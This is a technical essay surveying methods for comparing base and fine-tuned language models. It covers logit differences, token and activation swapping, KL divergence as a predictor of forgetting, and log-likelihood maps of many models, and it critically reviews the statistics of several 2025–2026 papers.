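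*Diff Mining* (2026) uses signed logit differences, the fine-tuned model's logits minus the base model's, to recover information about the fine-tuning data. The sign shows which tokens training made more likely. Combining the differences across many contexts can reveal a change that is much too small to notice at any one position.

Suppose fine-tuning a model on cake recipes raised the logit of "cake" by 1 relative to other tokens, even in unrelated texts. If "cake" previously had a probability of one in a million after some prefix, its probability is now 2.7 in a million. This adds about 0.000001 nats to the divergence, a thousandth of the rounding noise that Thinking Machines Lab measured, so ranking positions by KL would not reveal the change.

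If the logit difference varies across contexts with a standard deviation of 2, its average over 10,000 unrelated contexts has a standard error of 0.02. An average of 1 is then 50 standard errors from zero. Even with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, chance alone would rarely produce an average above 0.1 for any of them. This calculation assumes independent contexts, so it would be too optimistic for 10,000 positions from a few long documents.

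The logits need centering before they are compared, as in Nielsen and colleagues' logit distance. Otherwise, if fine-tuning raised every logit by 1, every token would appear to have become more likely, although the probabilities had not changed.

A KL map is good at finding a large change after a particular kind of prefix, such as a refusal that appears only after dangerous requests. Averaging logit differences over unrelated texts would dilute that change, but it can pick up a slight preference that is present everywhere. Neither method's list of tokens identifies the training data by itself. A model could favor "cake" because it trained on recipes, restaurant reviews or stories about birthdays. A researcher would have to form a guess from the other tokens that rose with "cake", then test it with new prompts.

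## Swapping experiments: whether the high-divergence tokens matter

In the answer about Paris, the largest divergence was at "Sure", which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. To find out which differences matter, a researcher has to change the tokens at high-divergence positions and see whether the answers change.

### One model writes, the other chooses some tokens

*Sparse but Critical* calls its version of this experiment cross-sampling:

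1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and the program computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, the program draws the next token from the second model. Otherwise it draws from the first.
3. The program adds the token to the text that both models read, and returns to step 1.
4. Once the second model has intervened a set number of times (the budget), the first model finishes the response alone.

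In the forward direction, the base model generates the response, and the trained model intervenes by choosing some of the tokens. The reverse direction swaps these roles. Many interventions change nothing, because both models would have drawn the same token. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the trained model intervened about 75 times per response but changed only 38 tokens. The table gives the number of tokens changed for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024.

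| Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens is enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, or to remove the trained model's gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed, so the gain doesn't depend on one decisive token. When base tokens replaced the trained model's choices, most of them looked reasonable, and a reader would often have considered the two choices interchangeable. But small differences in wording can still lead to different solutions, because each token becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

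The counts depend on the threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 nats in these four runs. SimpleRL's forward run used 0.03 and DAPO's used 0.08, so the ratio of 38 to 280 isn't an exact comparison of how much the two kinds of training changed the models. The program also swaps at every position above the threshold until the budget runs out, whether or not the position matters, so the counts aren't the smallest number of swaps that would work.

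### How much of the result the design guarantees

As the threshold approaches zero, the trained model chooses every token on which the two models differ at all. With no limit on the budget, the forward mixture then becomes the trained model and must have the same accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* proves a more general limit for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{trained})\;\le\;\varepsilon\cdot\mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

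where ε is the threshold and N₀ is the number of tokens in a response that the base model chooses. This follows from the chain rule. Where the trained model chooses the token, the mixture and the trained model have the same next-token distribution, so the divergence is zero. Everywhere else it is at most ε.

With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 900 tokens from the base model, the total divergence could be as high as 27 nats, which allows almost any difference in behavior. But most positions are far below the threshold. If the 900 tokens average 0.0005 nats, the total is 0.45 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in accuracy to 47 percentage points. The map alone doesn't show that the actual difference is close to zero, but the experiment does, so the many small divergences that remain don't add up to a noticeable loss of accuracy.

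Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, but it is almost entirely circular. They tested four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500 at temperature 0, so each model always chose its most probable token. Wherever the trained model preferred a different token from the base model, the program used the trained model's choice, so the output was the trained model's own answer. This replaced about 1–4% of tokens and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as evidence that these few choices cause the whole gain.

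However, the rule guarantees the exact match. When both models prefer the same token, the program writes that token, and when they disagree, it writes the trained model's. The output would therefore match the trained model's own response even if the models disagreed on 90% of tokens. The experiment is informative because it shows how few tokens they disagreed on.

In another version of the experiment, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking whether the models disagreed. This rule applied to 1.2–8.3% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's for one pair, came close for another, and was clearly higher than the base model's for the other two. So most of the important choices in these pairs seem to occur where the base model is uncertain.

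### Other positions and other tokens

One useful control makes the same number of swaps at random positions. The appendix to *Sparse but Critical* reports this control for DAPO in the forward direction on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose much more slowly than with swaps at high-divergence positions. But the comparison counts swaps that leave the token unchanged. Since over 83% of positions in DAPO's responses had near-zero divergence, most random swaps probably redrew a token from almost the same distribution. The control confirms the expected result that swaps need to occur where the models differ.

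A stricter control would use the trained model's tokens only at low-divergence positions. The appendix doesn't report this control, but the reverse runs are nearly the same test. In those runs on AIME 2024, the trained model chose about 85–92% of the tokens, including every token at a low-divergence position. Accuracy still fell to the base model's level, so the trained model's choices at those positions are not enough to produce its accuracy.

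The reverse runs lack a control for disruption. The trained model might do worse simply because some of its tokens are replaced, whatever the replacements are. To test this, researchers could replace the same number of tokens at the same positions with the trained model's own second choices. If accuracy fell just as far, the collapse would show that accuracy is sensitive to changes at these positions, but not that the base model's choices are particularly bad.

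Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran better controls in the forward direction. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained with GRPO on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, generating 16 responses to each problem. They used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This sampling is random, so the result doesn't have to match the trained model's.

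| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The swaps recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109% from resampling the problems. Every response with swaps began with "Alright", and forcing that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger effect from forcing the opening, which recovered most of the gain in its comparison. The divergence between its base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens. The importance of the first few tokens evidently depends on the models and problems.

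The third row of the table is a control for whether the swaps help only by making the base model less random at difficult points. Choosing the base model's top token instead of sampling added 1.5 points, while choosing the trained model's token added 5.2. Most of the 5.2-point gain therefore comes from the trained model's choice of token. The 1.5 points may be noise, since the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs.

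Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses with swaps, on problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were words such as "Wait" that often signal a pause to check the work. When they made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The word is useful only in the right place, which a rule based on the word alone doesn't find.

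The swaps also affect the response well beyond the swapped tokens. Responses with swaps averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. An early swap changes the text in which later disagreements arise, so the contributions of separate swaps can overlap. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating recovery rates as independent parts of the gain that add up to 100%.

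### Whether a mixture can beat the trained model

On AIME 2025, changing an average of 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, while SimpleRL alone scored 12.7%. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that a mixture of the two models can sometimes outperform the trained model. The difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the conclusion depends on how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

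Each score is an average over 30 problems with 32 responses each, or 960 responses. If all the problems were equally difficult, the standard errors would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.127\times0.873}{960}}=1.07\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.14\times0.86}{960}}=1.12\%.$$

The standard error of the difference is then √(1.07² + 1.12²), or about 1.55 points, and the observed difference is only 0.8 standard errors.

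Real competition problems vary in difficulty, which reduces this noise, because a problem that a model always solves or never solves gives the same result every time. If both models solved the same six problems about two-thirds of the time and never solved the others, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1 point. The observed difference would then be 1.3 standard errors, still below the two that researchers usually require.

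These calculations cover only the noise from drawing new responses to the same 30 problems. Generalizing to competition mathematics as a whole adds uncertainty from the choice of problems. If the mixture's true advantage varied between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, the overall standard error would be at least 2 points.

The choice of budget could also add a bias. The researchers measured accuracy at many budgets, and the highest measured accuracy is probably partly luck. If ten budgets had the same true accuracy and independent errors of 1 point each, the highest measurement would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because neighboring budgets share much of their text. But if the researchers chose the budget after seeing the results, even a modest bias would account for much of the 1.3 points.

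This evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that this mixture beats the trained model. Evaluations of a single model can differ by more than 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their trained model six times on AIME 2025 and got scores from 20.4% to 23.3%. The evidence for the main result of the swapping experiments is much stronger. On AIME 2024, SimpleRL's tokens raised the base model's accuracy by about 17 points, or roughly ten standard errors.

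The evidence is better that a mixture can outperform the trained model when it gets many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' mixture solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 11.0 points. The mixture's answers were also more varied, which probably helps with hard problems. However, the mixture requires running both models at every token.

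### Swapping activations instead of tokens

Token swaps show which choices matter for the answer, but not what changed inside the model to produce them. Researchers can study those changes by swapping activations, the vectors that one layer of a model passes to the next. A base model and its chat version have the same layer structure, so researchers can run text through the first half of the base model and pass the activations to the second half of the chat model. The KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the combined model's predictions then measures how much the differences in the first half affect the output.

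In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used such a layer hybrid of Google's Gemma 2 2B to evaluate crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared list of features. For each feature, it learns one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. A feature whose base vector is almost zero appears to exist only in the chat model. They found features of this kind for harmful requests and for false statements by the user, among others.

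They tested these features by adding their chat vectors to the base model's activations and running the second half of the chat model on the result. If the features account for the differences between the models, KL(hybrid||chat) should fall. The share removed is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{patched hybrid}\,\|\,\text{chat})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{hybrid}\,\|\,\text{chat})}.$$

On 512 responses that the chat model had written, replacing the base version of every feature with its chat version removed 59% of the divergence. Over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, where the divergence was more than three times as high, it removed 78%. (The researchers skipped the first token to keep the comparison with a later test fair.)

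The test also exposed a problem with an earlier way of training crosscoders, which penalizes the size of the feature vectors and can push a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model uses the feature. Minder and colleagues compared this method with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead. With all features replaced, both kinds of crosscoder removed almost the same share of the divergence, so this result does not show which method is better.

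The researchers took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into two halves. With BatchTopK, the half that looked more chat-specific removed 50% of the divergence over tokens 2 to 10, and the other half removed 6%. With the older method, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Both halves contain the same number of features, so adding more vectors can't explain the gap with BatchTopK.

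### What a share of the divergence can attribute

The percentages of divergence removed by different replacements can add up to more than 100%, so the 59% can't be read as the share of chat training's changes that the crosscoder explains. A crosscoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so each model's activations consist of a part that the features describe and an error. In another of Minder and colleagues' tests, replacing only the base model's error with the chat model's removed slightly more of the divergence over full responses than replacing all the features did. Each replacement removed about 60%, but doing both turns the base activations into the chat activations exactly, which must remove 100%.

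The shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't proportional to the distance between two models' predictions. For small differences, it grows with the square of that distance. Suppose two patches each move the hybrid halfway to the chat model in the same direction. Either patch alone halves the distance and leaves a quarter of the divergence, so it removes 75%. If a and b are the changes that two patches make to the logits, and together they close the whole gap, then for small changes

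$$\text{share}(a)+\text{share}(b)\;\approx\;1+\frac{2\,a\cdot b}{\|a+b\|^2},$$

with the dot product and the lengths weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The shares add up to 100% only if the patches push the predictions in unrelated directions.

The share also refers to the hybrid's divergence from the chat model, not the base model's. The hybrid already contains the second half of the chat model, so its divergence leaves out any effect of chat training that arises entirely in those layers. It may also include errors that neither original model makes, because the second half of the chat model receives activations it never received in training. Repeating the test with the switch at other layers would show how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

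A rare but important change can account for a very small share of the total divergence. Suppose the hybrid diverges from the chat model by an average of 0.3 nats per token over 1,000 responses of 200 tokens, or 60,000 nats in total. If ten of the responses should be refusals, and the missing refusal accounts for 20 nats in each, a feature that completely restored refusals would remove only 200 nats, or about 0.3% of the divergence. Ranked by overall share, it would fall far below features for greetings or formatting, so a researcher interested in refusals should measure the share on harmful requests alone.

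Very different patches can also remove similar amounts of the divergence. Chat models use template tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Minder and colleagues replaced all of the base model's activations at these tokens only, the remaining divergence was 0.24 nats per token over full responses and 0.51 over tokens 2 to 10. This patch worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. The two patches probably restore much of the same information, since 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. Applying both patches at once would show how much they overlap.

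Finally, the hybrid predicts tokens in responses that the chat model wrote, so it never has to continue its own text. To test whether the features restore the chat model's behavior, not just its predictions, researchers could let the patched hybrid write its own responses and count how often it refuses a request or corrects a false statement.

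## Correlation studies: divergence as a predictor of forgetting and as a map of models

Swapping experiments compare two models at a time. Researchers with dozens of fine-tuned versions of a model can also compute one divergence for each version and check whether it predicts another property, such as how much that version has forgotten.

### Predicting what a model forgets

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that KL(base||fine-tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. If so, a developer could monitor forgetting during training without testing the model on any old task.

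They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

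Comparing possible predictors took far more runs than was practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network instead. They trained it on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at recognizing clothing. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct. A picture of a 2 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. Each of five training methods gave about 500 results, including checkpoints saved during training.

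For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variance in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor in the toy experiment | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base\|\|fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned\|\|base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
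| Squared differences in output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from this toy experiment, while the R² for the language models was 0.71. The predictors were also compared only in the toy experiment, so it is unknown whether KL would outperform the others by as much in a language model.

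Many of the 500 results per method come from checkpoints of the same training run, so they aren't independent. Divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during training, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. But the distance the weights move also grows during training, and it predicted forgetting much less well, so training length can't be the whole explanation.

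The researchers could compute the divergence exactly in the toy experiment because there were only ten possible labels. For language models, they call the divergence "approximate" without describing the estimator, and they attribute the looser fit partly to noise in the estimate.

### Two directions in one argument

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theory of why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. Keeping only its correct responses, in their original proportions, gives a new distribution that is always right. Of all such distributions, this one has the lowest KL(new||base), which is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats. They prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model with the lowest KL(new||base).

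The theorem is about minimizing KL(fine-tuned||base), but the paper's preferred predictor is KL(base||fine-tuned). If the fine-tuned model is always right, KL(base||fine-tuned) is infinite, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers that the fine-tuned model never gives. The table shows both divergences when training raises accuracy from 25% without changing the relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones.

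| Accuracy after training | KL(fine-tuned\|\|base) | KL(base\|\|fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.32 | 2.89 |
| 99.99% | 1.39 | 6.35 |

Making the last errors rarer more than doubles the predictor, but it is hard to see why forgetting would double too. The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy experiment, at 0.96 and 0.93, so the data give no strong reason to prefer the direction that more than doubles.

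### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but in their experiments the divergence predicted the amount of forgetting less well. They trained two small models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They fine-tuned one set of models on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ("SFT" in the table) and another on the base model's own correct responses ("Self-SFT"), and trained a third with GRPO. They estimated KL(base||fine-tuned) on 100 examples from the new task. Each cell gives the divergence, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points.

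| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

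The correlation across all 18 models is 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Fitting a quadratic, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, raises R² only to 0.30.

GRPO had the lowest divergence and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, however, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six. For example, the Qwen model trained on MMLU with the larger model's responses had three times the divergence of the one trained on its own responses, but it lost 11.9 points while the other lost 14.0.

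### How much noise could explain

Errors in the measured divergence weaken its correlation with forgetting. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the models, with the rest coming from error. Random error increases the spread of the measured values without making them vary any more closely with forgetting. The expected correlation is therefore

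$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

If the KL estimates have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.9 with forgetting appears as 0.9 × √0.7 ≈ 0.75. Noise in the measure of forgetting lowers this further, multiplying it by the square root of that measure's reliability.

The observed R² is the true R² multiplied by the combined reliability. If the true R² for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models were 0.96, as in the toy setting, a combined reliability of 0.74 would reduce it to the observed 0.71. That is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the reliability.

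Noise in the divergence estimates could lower an R² of 0.71 to the 0.27 in Chen and colleagues' data only if the estimates had a reliability of about 0.38. Given how widely the 18 divergences range, the typical error would then be about 70% of the reported value. For an average over 100 examples to be that noisy, single examples would have to vary by about seven times their mean. That could happen if a few responses dominate the average, but the table suggests a simpler explanation.

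The eight models with supervised fine-tuning on MMLU and Countdown had similar average drops, 22 points for MMLU and 25 for Countdown, but their average divergences were 25 and 949, a 38-fold difference. The divergences appear to be totals per response, so longer responses and changes in answer format could easily produce a difference this large between tasks. Within each task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. The low overall correlation therefore comes largely from putting three tasks on one scale.

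Each of those higher correlations comes from only six models and depends heavily on the contrast between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. Without the two GRPO models, the correlation for Countdown falls from 0.90 to −0.18. The results are good evidence that the method with low divergence also produces little forgetting, but weak evidence that, among models trained with similar methods, those with larger divergence forget more.

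Noise matters more for these closer comparisons. If the divergences of 39.3 and 48.4 for the Llama models trained on MMLU each had an independent standard error of 20%, the standard error of their difference would be 12.5, which is larger than the difference of 9.1. Each cell also comes from a single training run, and another run might well have given a drop a few points higher or lower.

Researchers can estimate the reliability by computing each model's divergence separately on two halves of the prompts. If the two sets of values correlate at h across models, the reliability of the full measurement is about 2h/(1 + h). A correlation of 0.54 between the halves would give a reliability of 0.70. The calculation should cover one task at a time, because large differences between tasks would make even a noisy measurement look reliable.

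### Does the divergence cause the forgetting?

A small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its old skills. In the toy experiment, one input indicates whether the picture shows a digit or clothing. A network could therefore lose all its accuracy on clothing without changing any of its predictions about digits, or change all its digit predictions and still classify clothing perfectly. If divergence predicts forgetting, it must be because of how training usually changes a network.

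Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by changing the labels used for supervised fine-tuning. One set of labels kept the base model's proportions among the correct digits. For example, if the base model labeled a picture "2" 30% of the time, "4" 10% of the time, and never as any other correct digit, the new label was "2" three times out of four and "4" otherwise. Networks trained on these labels forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Two arbitrary sets of labels caused more forgetting, but the results fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. Networks trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning forgot about as little as that network had.

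These experiments show that low forgetting in the toy setting doesn't require reinforcement learning. They don't establish that the divergence causes forgetting, because labels close to the base model's own predictions also require smaller changes inside the network. Those changes may cause the forgetting, and the divergence may just be a good indicator of their size.

The choice of training text matters for language models. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's current responses and whether they also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used current responses reached the same accuracy with less divergence and less forgetting than the others. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

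Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT models are harder to reconcile with the theory. They learned from the base model's own correct responses, which in the proof form the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. Yet the Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points, and its divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Training on a target close to the base model evidently doesn't keep the trained model close to it. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data worked better. The models then forgot little or nothing and matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

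When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. In the other cases, the penalty is probably not a common cause of GRPO's low divergence and low forgetting in the table.

A direct test would compare models trained with different methods that reached the same divergence on the same task. The closest pair in the table is the Llama model trained on MMLU with GRPO, which had a divergence of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points, and the Qwen model trained on its own correct responses, which had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. This is only weak evidence that the training method matters beyond its effect on the divergence, because the base models also differ. The same comparison on one base model, with several runs per method and a full-vocabulary estimate, would be much more informative.

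### Placing a thousand models on one map

A study of forgetting compares each fine-tuned model with its base model. Comparing every model with every other takes far more work, since 1,018 models form more than half a million pairs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* avoids the separate comparisons by running every model once on the same texts. A model's log-likelihood vector lists the log-probabilities that it gives to each text:

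$$\ell_p=\big(\log p(x_1),\,\log p(x_2),\,\ldots,\,\log p(x_N)\big).$$

The method then subtracts each model's average from its vector. (It also subtracts each text's average over all models, which makes the vectors easier to read but doesn't change the distances between them.) Writing c for a centered vector, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2N}\,\|c_p-c_q\|^2.$$

Suppose p gives three texts log-probabilities of −100, −220 and −310, and q gives them −102, −219 and −308. The differences are 2, −1 and −2, and their average is −0.33. Subtracting the average leaves 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67. The squares add up to 8.67, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives about 1.4 nats per text.

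It may seem odd that a squared distance should approximate KL, which is an average of log ratios and has no squares in it. The reason is that probabilities add up to 1. Let d(x) = log p(x) − log q(x). Averaged over texts from p, the ratio q/p = e<sup>−d</sup> is exactly 1, as in the derivation of the ratio-corrected estimator. Taking the logarithm and expanding it gives

$$0=\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-d}\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_p[d]+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p[d]-\ldots$$

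The average of d is KL(p||q), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p[d].$$

Dividing the squared distance between centered vectors by N gives the variance of d over the texts. The paper proves a more general version, in which the texts can come from any distribution close to both models.

The map needs only the probability each model assigns to each whole text, so it works for models with different tokenizers. Processing 10,000 texts with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. A linear model fitted to the map's coordinates predicted average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. The paper warns that this result may be optimistic, because closely related models can appear in both the fitting and test data.

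### When the distances stop being divergences

The omitted terms in the expansion are negligible only if the log ratios are small or roughly normally distributed over texts from p. In the two-token example, the log ratio of the rare token is 9.21. Half the variance of the log ratio is 0.42 when the tokens come from p and 0.00004 when they come from q, while the true KL(p||q) is 0.082. The formula also gives the same value for KL(p||q) and KL(q||p), so it can be accurate only where the two are nearly equal.

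Most distances on the map are far too large for the approximation to be reliable. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the method to many kinds of model, using the same 10,000 texts. They report divergence in bits per byte to make texts of different lengths comparable. The average text has 972 bytes, so 1 bit per byte is about 674 nats per text.

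| Models compared | Median, bits per byte | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 7 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 45 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 | 81 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 270 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 300 |
| Different sizes of the same model family | 0.48 | 320 |
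| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 | 640 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 1,480 |
| Adjacent layers of one model | 3.0 | 2,020 |

At about four bytes per token, the median for fine-tuning is roughly 1.1 nats per token, a sizable difference even for a single token.

The map relies on the assumption that the models are close to the distribution of the texts, and this assumption can be used to check its figures for different model sizes. If the texts resemble what the larger model would write, KL(larger||smaller) is about the smaller model's prediction loss minus the larger one's. Kishino and colleagues estimate a divergence of 1.7 bits per byte between two Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The lowest loss of any model they used was about 0.71 bits per byte, so the smaller Pythia model would need a loss of at least 2.4. Ordinary file compression reaches about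 2.4 bits per byte on English, and a language model of this size does much better. The true divergence is therefore probably several times smaller than 1.7, or the texts don't resemble the larger model's writing, in which case the approximation isn't valid either.

The tests in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* couldn't have revealed an error of this kind, because a correlation stays the same if every estimate is five times too high. In one test, the researchers compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found a correlation of 0.893 between exact token-level divergences, summed over each text, and a token-level version of the squared distance. In another, they compared 287 models with each other and found a correlation of 0.904, but the reference values were themselves squared distances between token log-probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that exact divergences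 between whole-text distributions are still infeasible to compute and that their token-level version tends to overestimate.

The distances are still useful for ordering and grouping models. Llama 3's nearest neighbor on the map, at 0.003 nats per text, appears to be a copy of it under another name. Most of the other close neighbors are fine-tuned versions.

### What the scale shows about training

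Checkpoints late in training were much closer together than early ones, at 0.011 bits per byte compared with 0.067, but the weights kept changing. Kishino and colleagues measured how far Pythia models moved from their step 120,000 checkpoints over the next 10,000 steps. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance on the map grew with only about the 0.2 power of that number. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the squared weight distance by about ten and the squared map distance by only about 1.6. A model whose predictions fluctuate around an almost fixed set would show this pattern.

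The map can also reveal training runs that went wrong. Two of the nine runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds ended up much further from the others, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

Fine-tuned models were usually closer to their base models than to a random model of the same type. But the distance varied widely across the 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median was 0.40 bits per byte, while the mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation 3.6.

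To compare layers, Kishino and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and treats the result as a prediction. The distances between adjacent layers were large and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 bits per byte. They warn that predictions read from early layers are very noisy. A large distance between early layers may mean only that the final output step doesn't suit their activations, since the model doesn't make its predictions directly from them.

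### How many texts, and which ones

The estimate's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If the differences in log-likelihood were normally distributed, the standard error would be √(2/N) of the estimate, which is 14% with 100 texts and 1.4% with 10,000. For two early Pythia checkpoints, Kishino and colleagues report 0.069 ± 0.0011 bits per byte, an error of 1.6%, which is close to the 1.4% expected for normal differences. For the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they report 1.7 ± 0.06, an error of 3.5%, which suggests that a few texts have unusually large differences.

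Squaring gives such texts a lot of influence. A single text whose log-likelihood differs by 1,000 nats adds 1,000² / (2 × 10,000) = 50 nats to the estimate, or 0.074 bits per byte, which is more than the median distance between early checkpoints. Both studies limit the problem by raising the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a common floor. For the Pythia checkpoints, Kishino and colleagues also removed the 300 texts with the most erratic changes, such as a long string of repeated symbols. They describe this step only for the pretraining comparisons. If the other comparisons kept these texts, the two sets of distances aren't quite on the same scale, which may partly explain the surprising result that 8-bit quantization moves a model further than a new random seed does.

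Drawing new texts from the same collection barely changes the distances. With a fresh sample of 10,000 texts, the distances between checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. But both samples come from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and Kishino and colleagues didn't test other kinds of text.

The mix of texts determines which changes the map can show. Its 10,000 texts include 925 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 22 emails. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's log-likelihoods on one kind of text by random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 20 nats, and leaves all other texts unchanged. In a collection of only the affected kind, the distance between the original and fine-tuned models would be 200 nats. On the map, it would be 18.5 nats if the affected texts were the code and 0.4 nats if they were the emails.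 A researcher interested in code can add more of it, as *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* suggests, but the new distances are then not comparable with the old ones.

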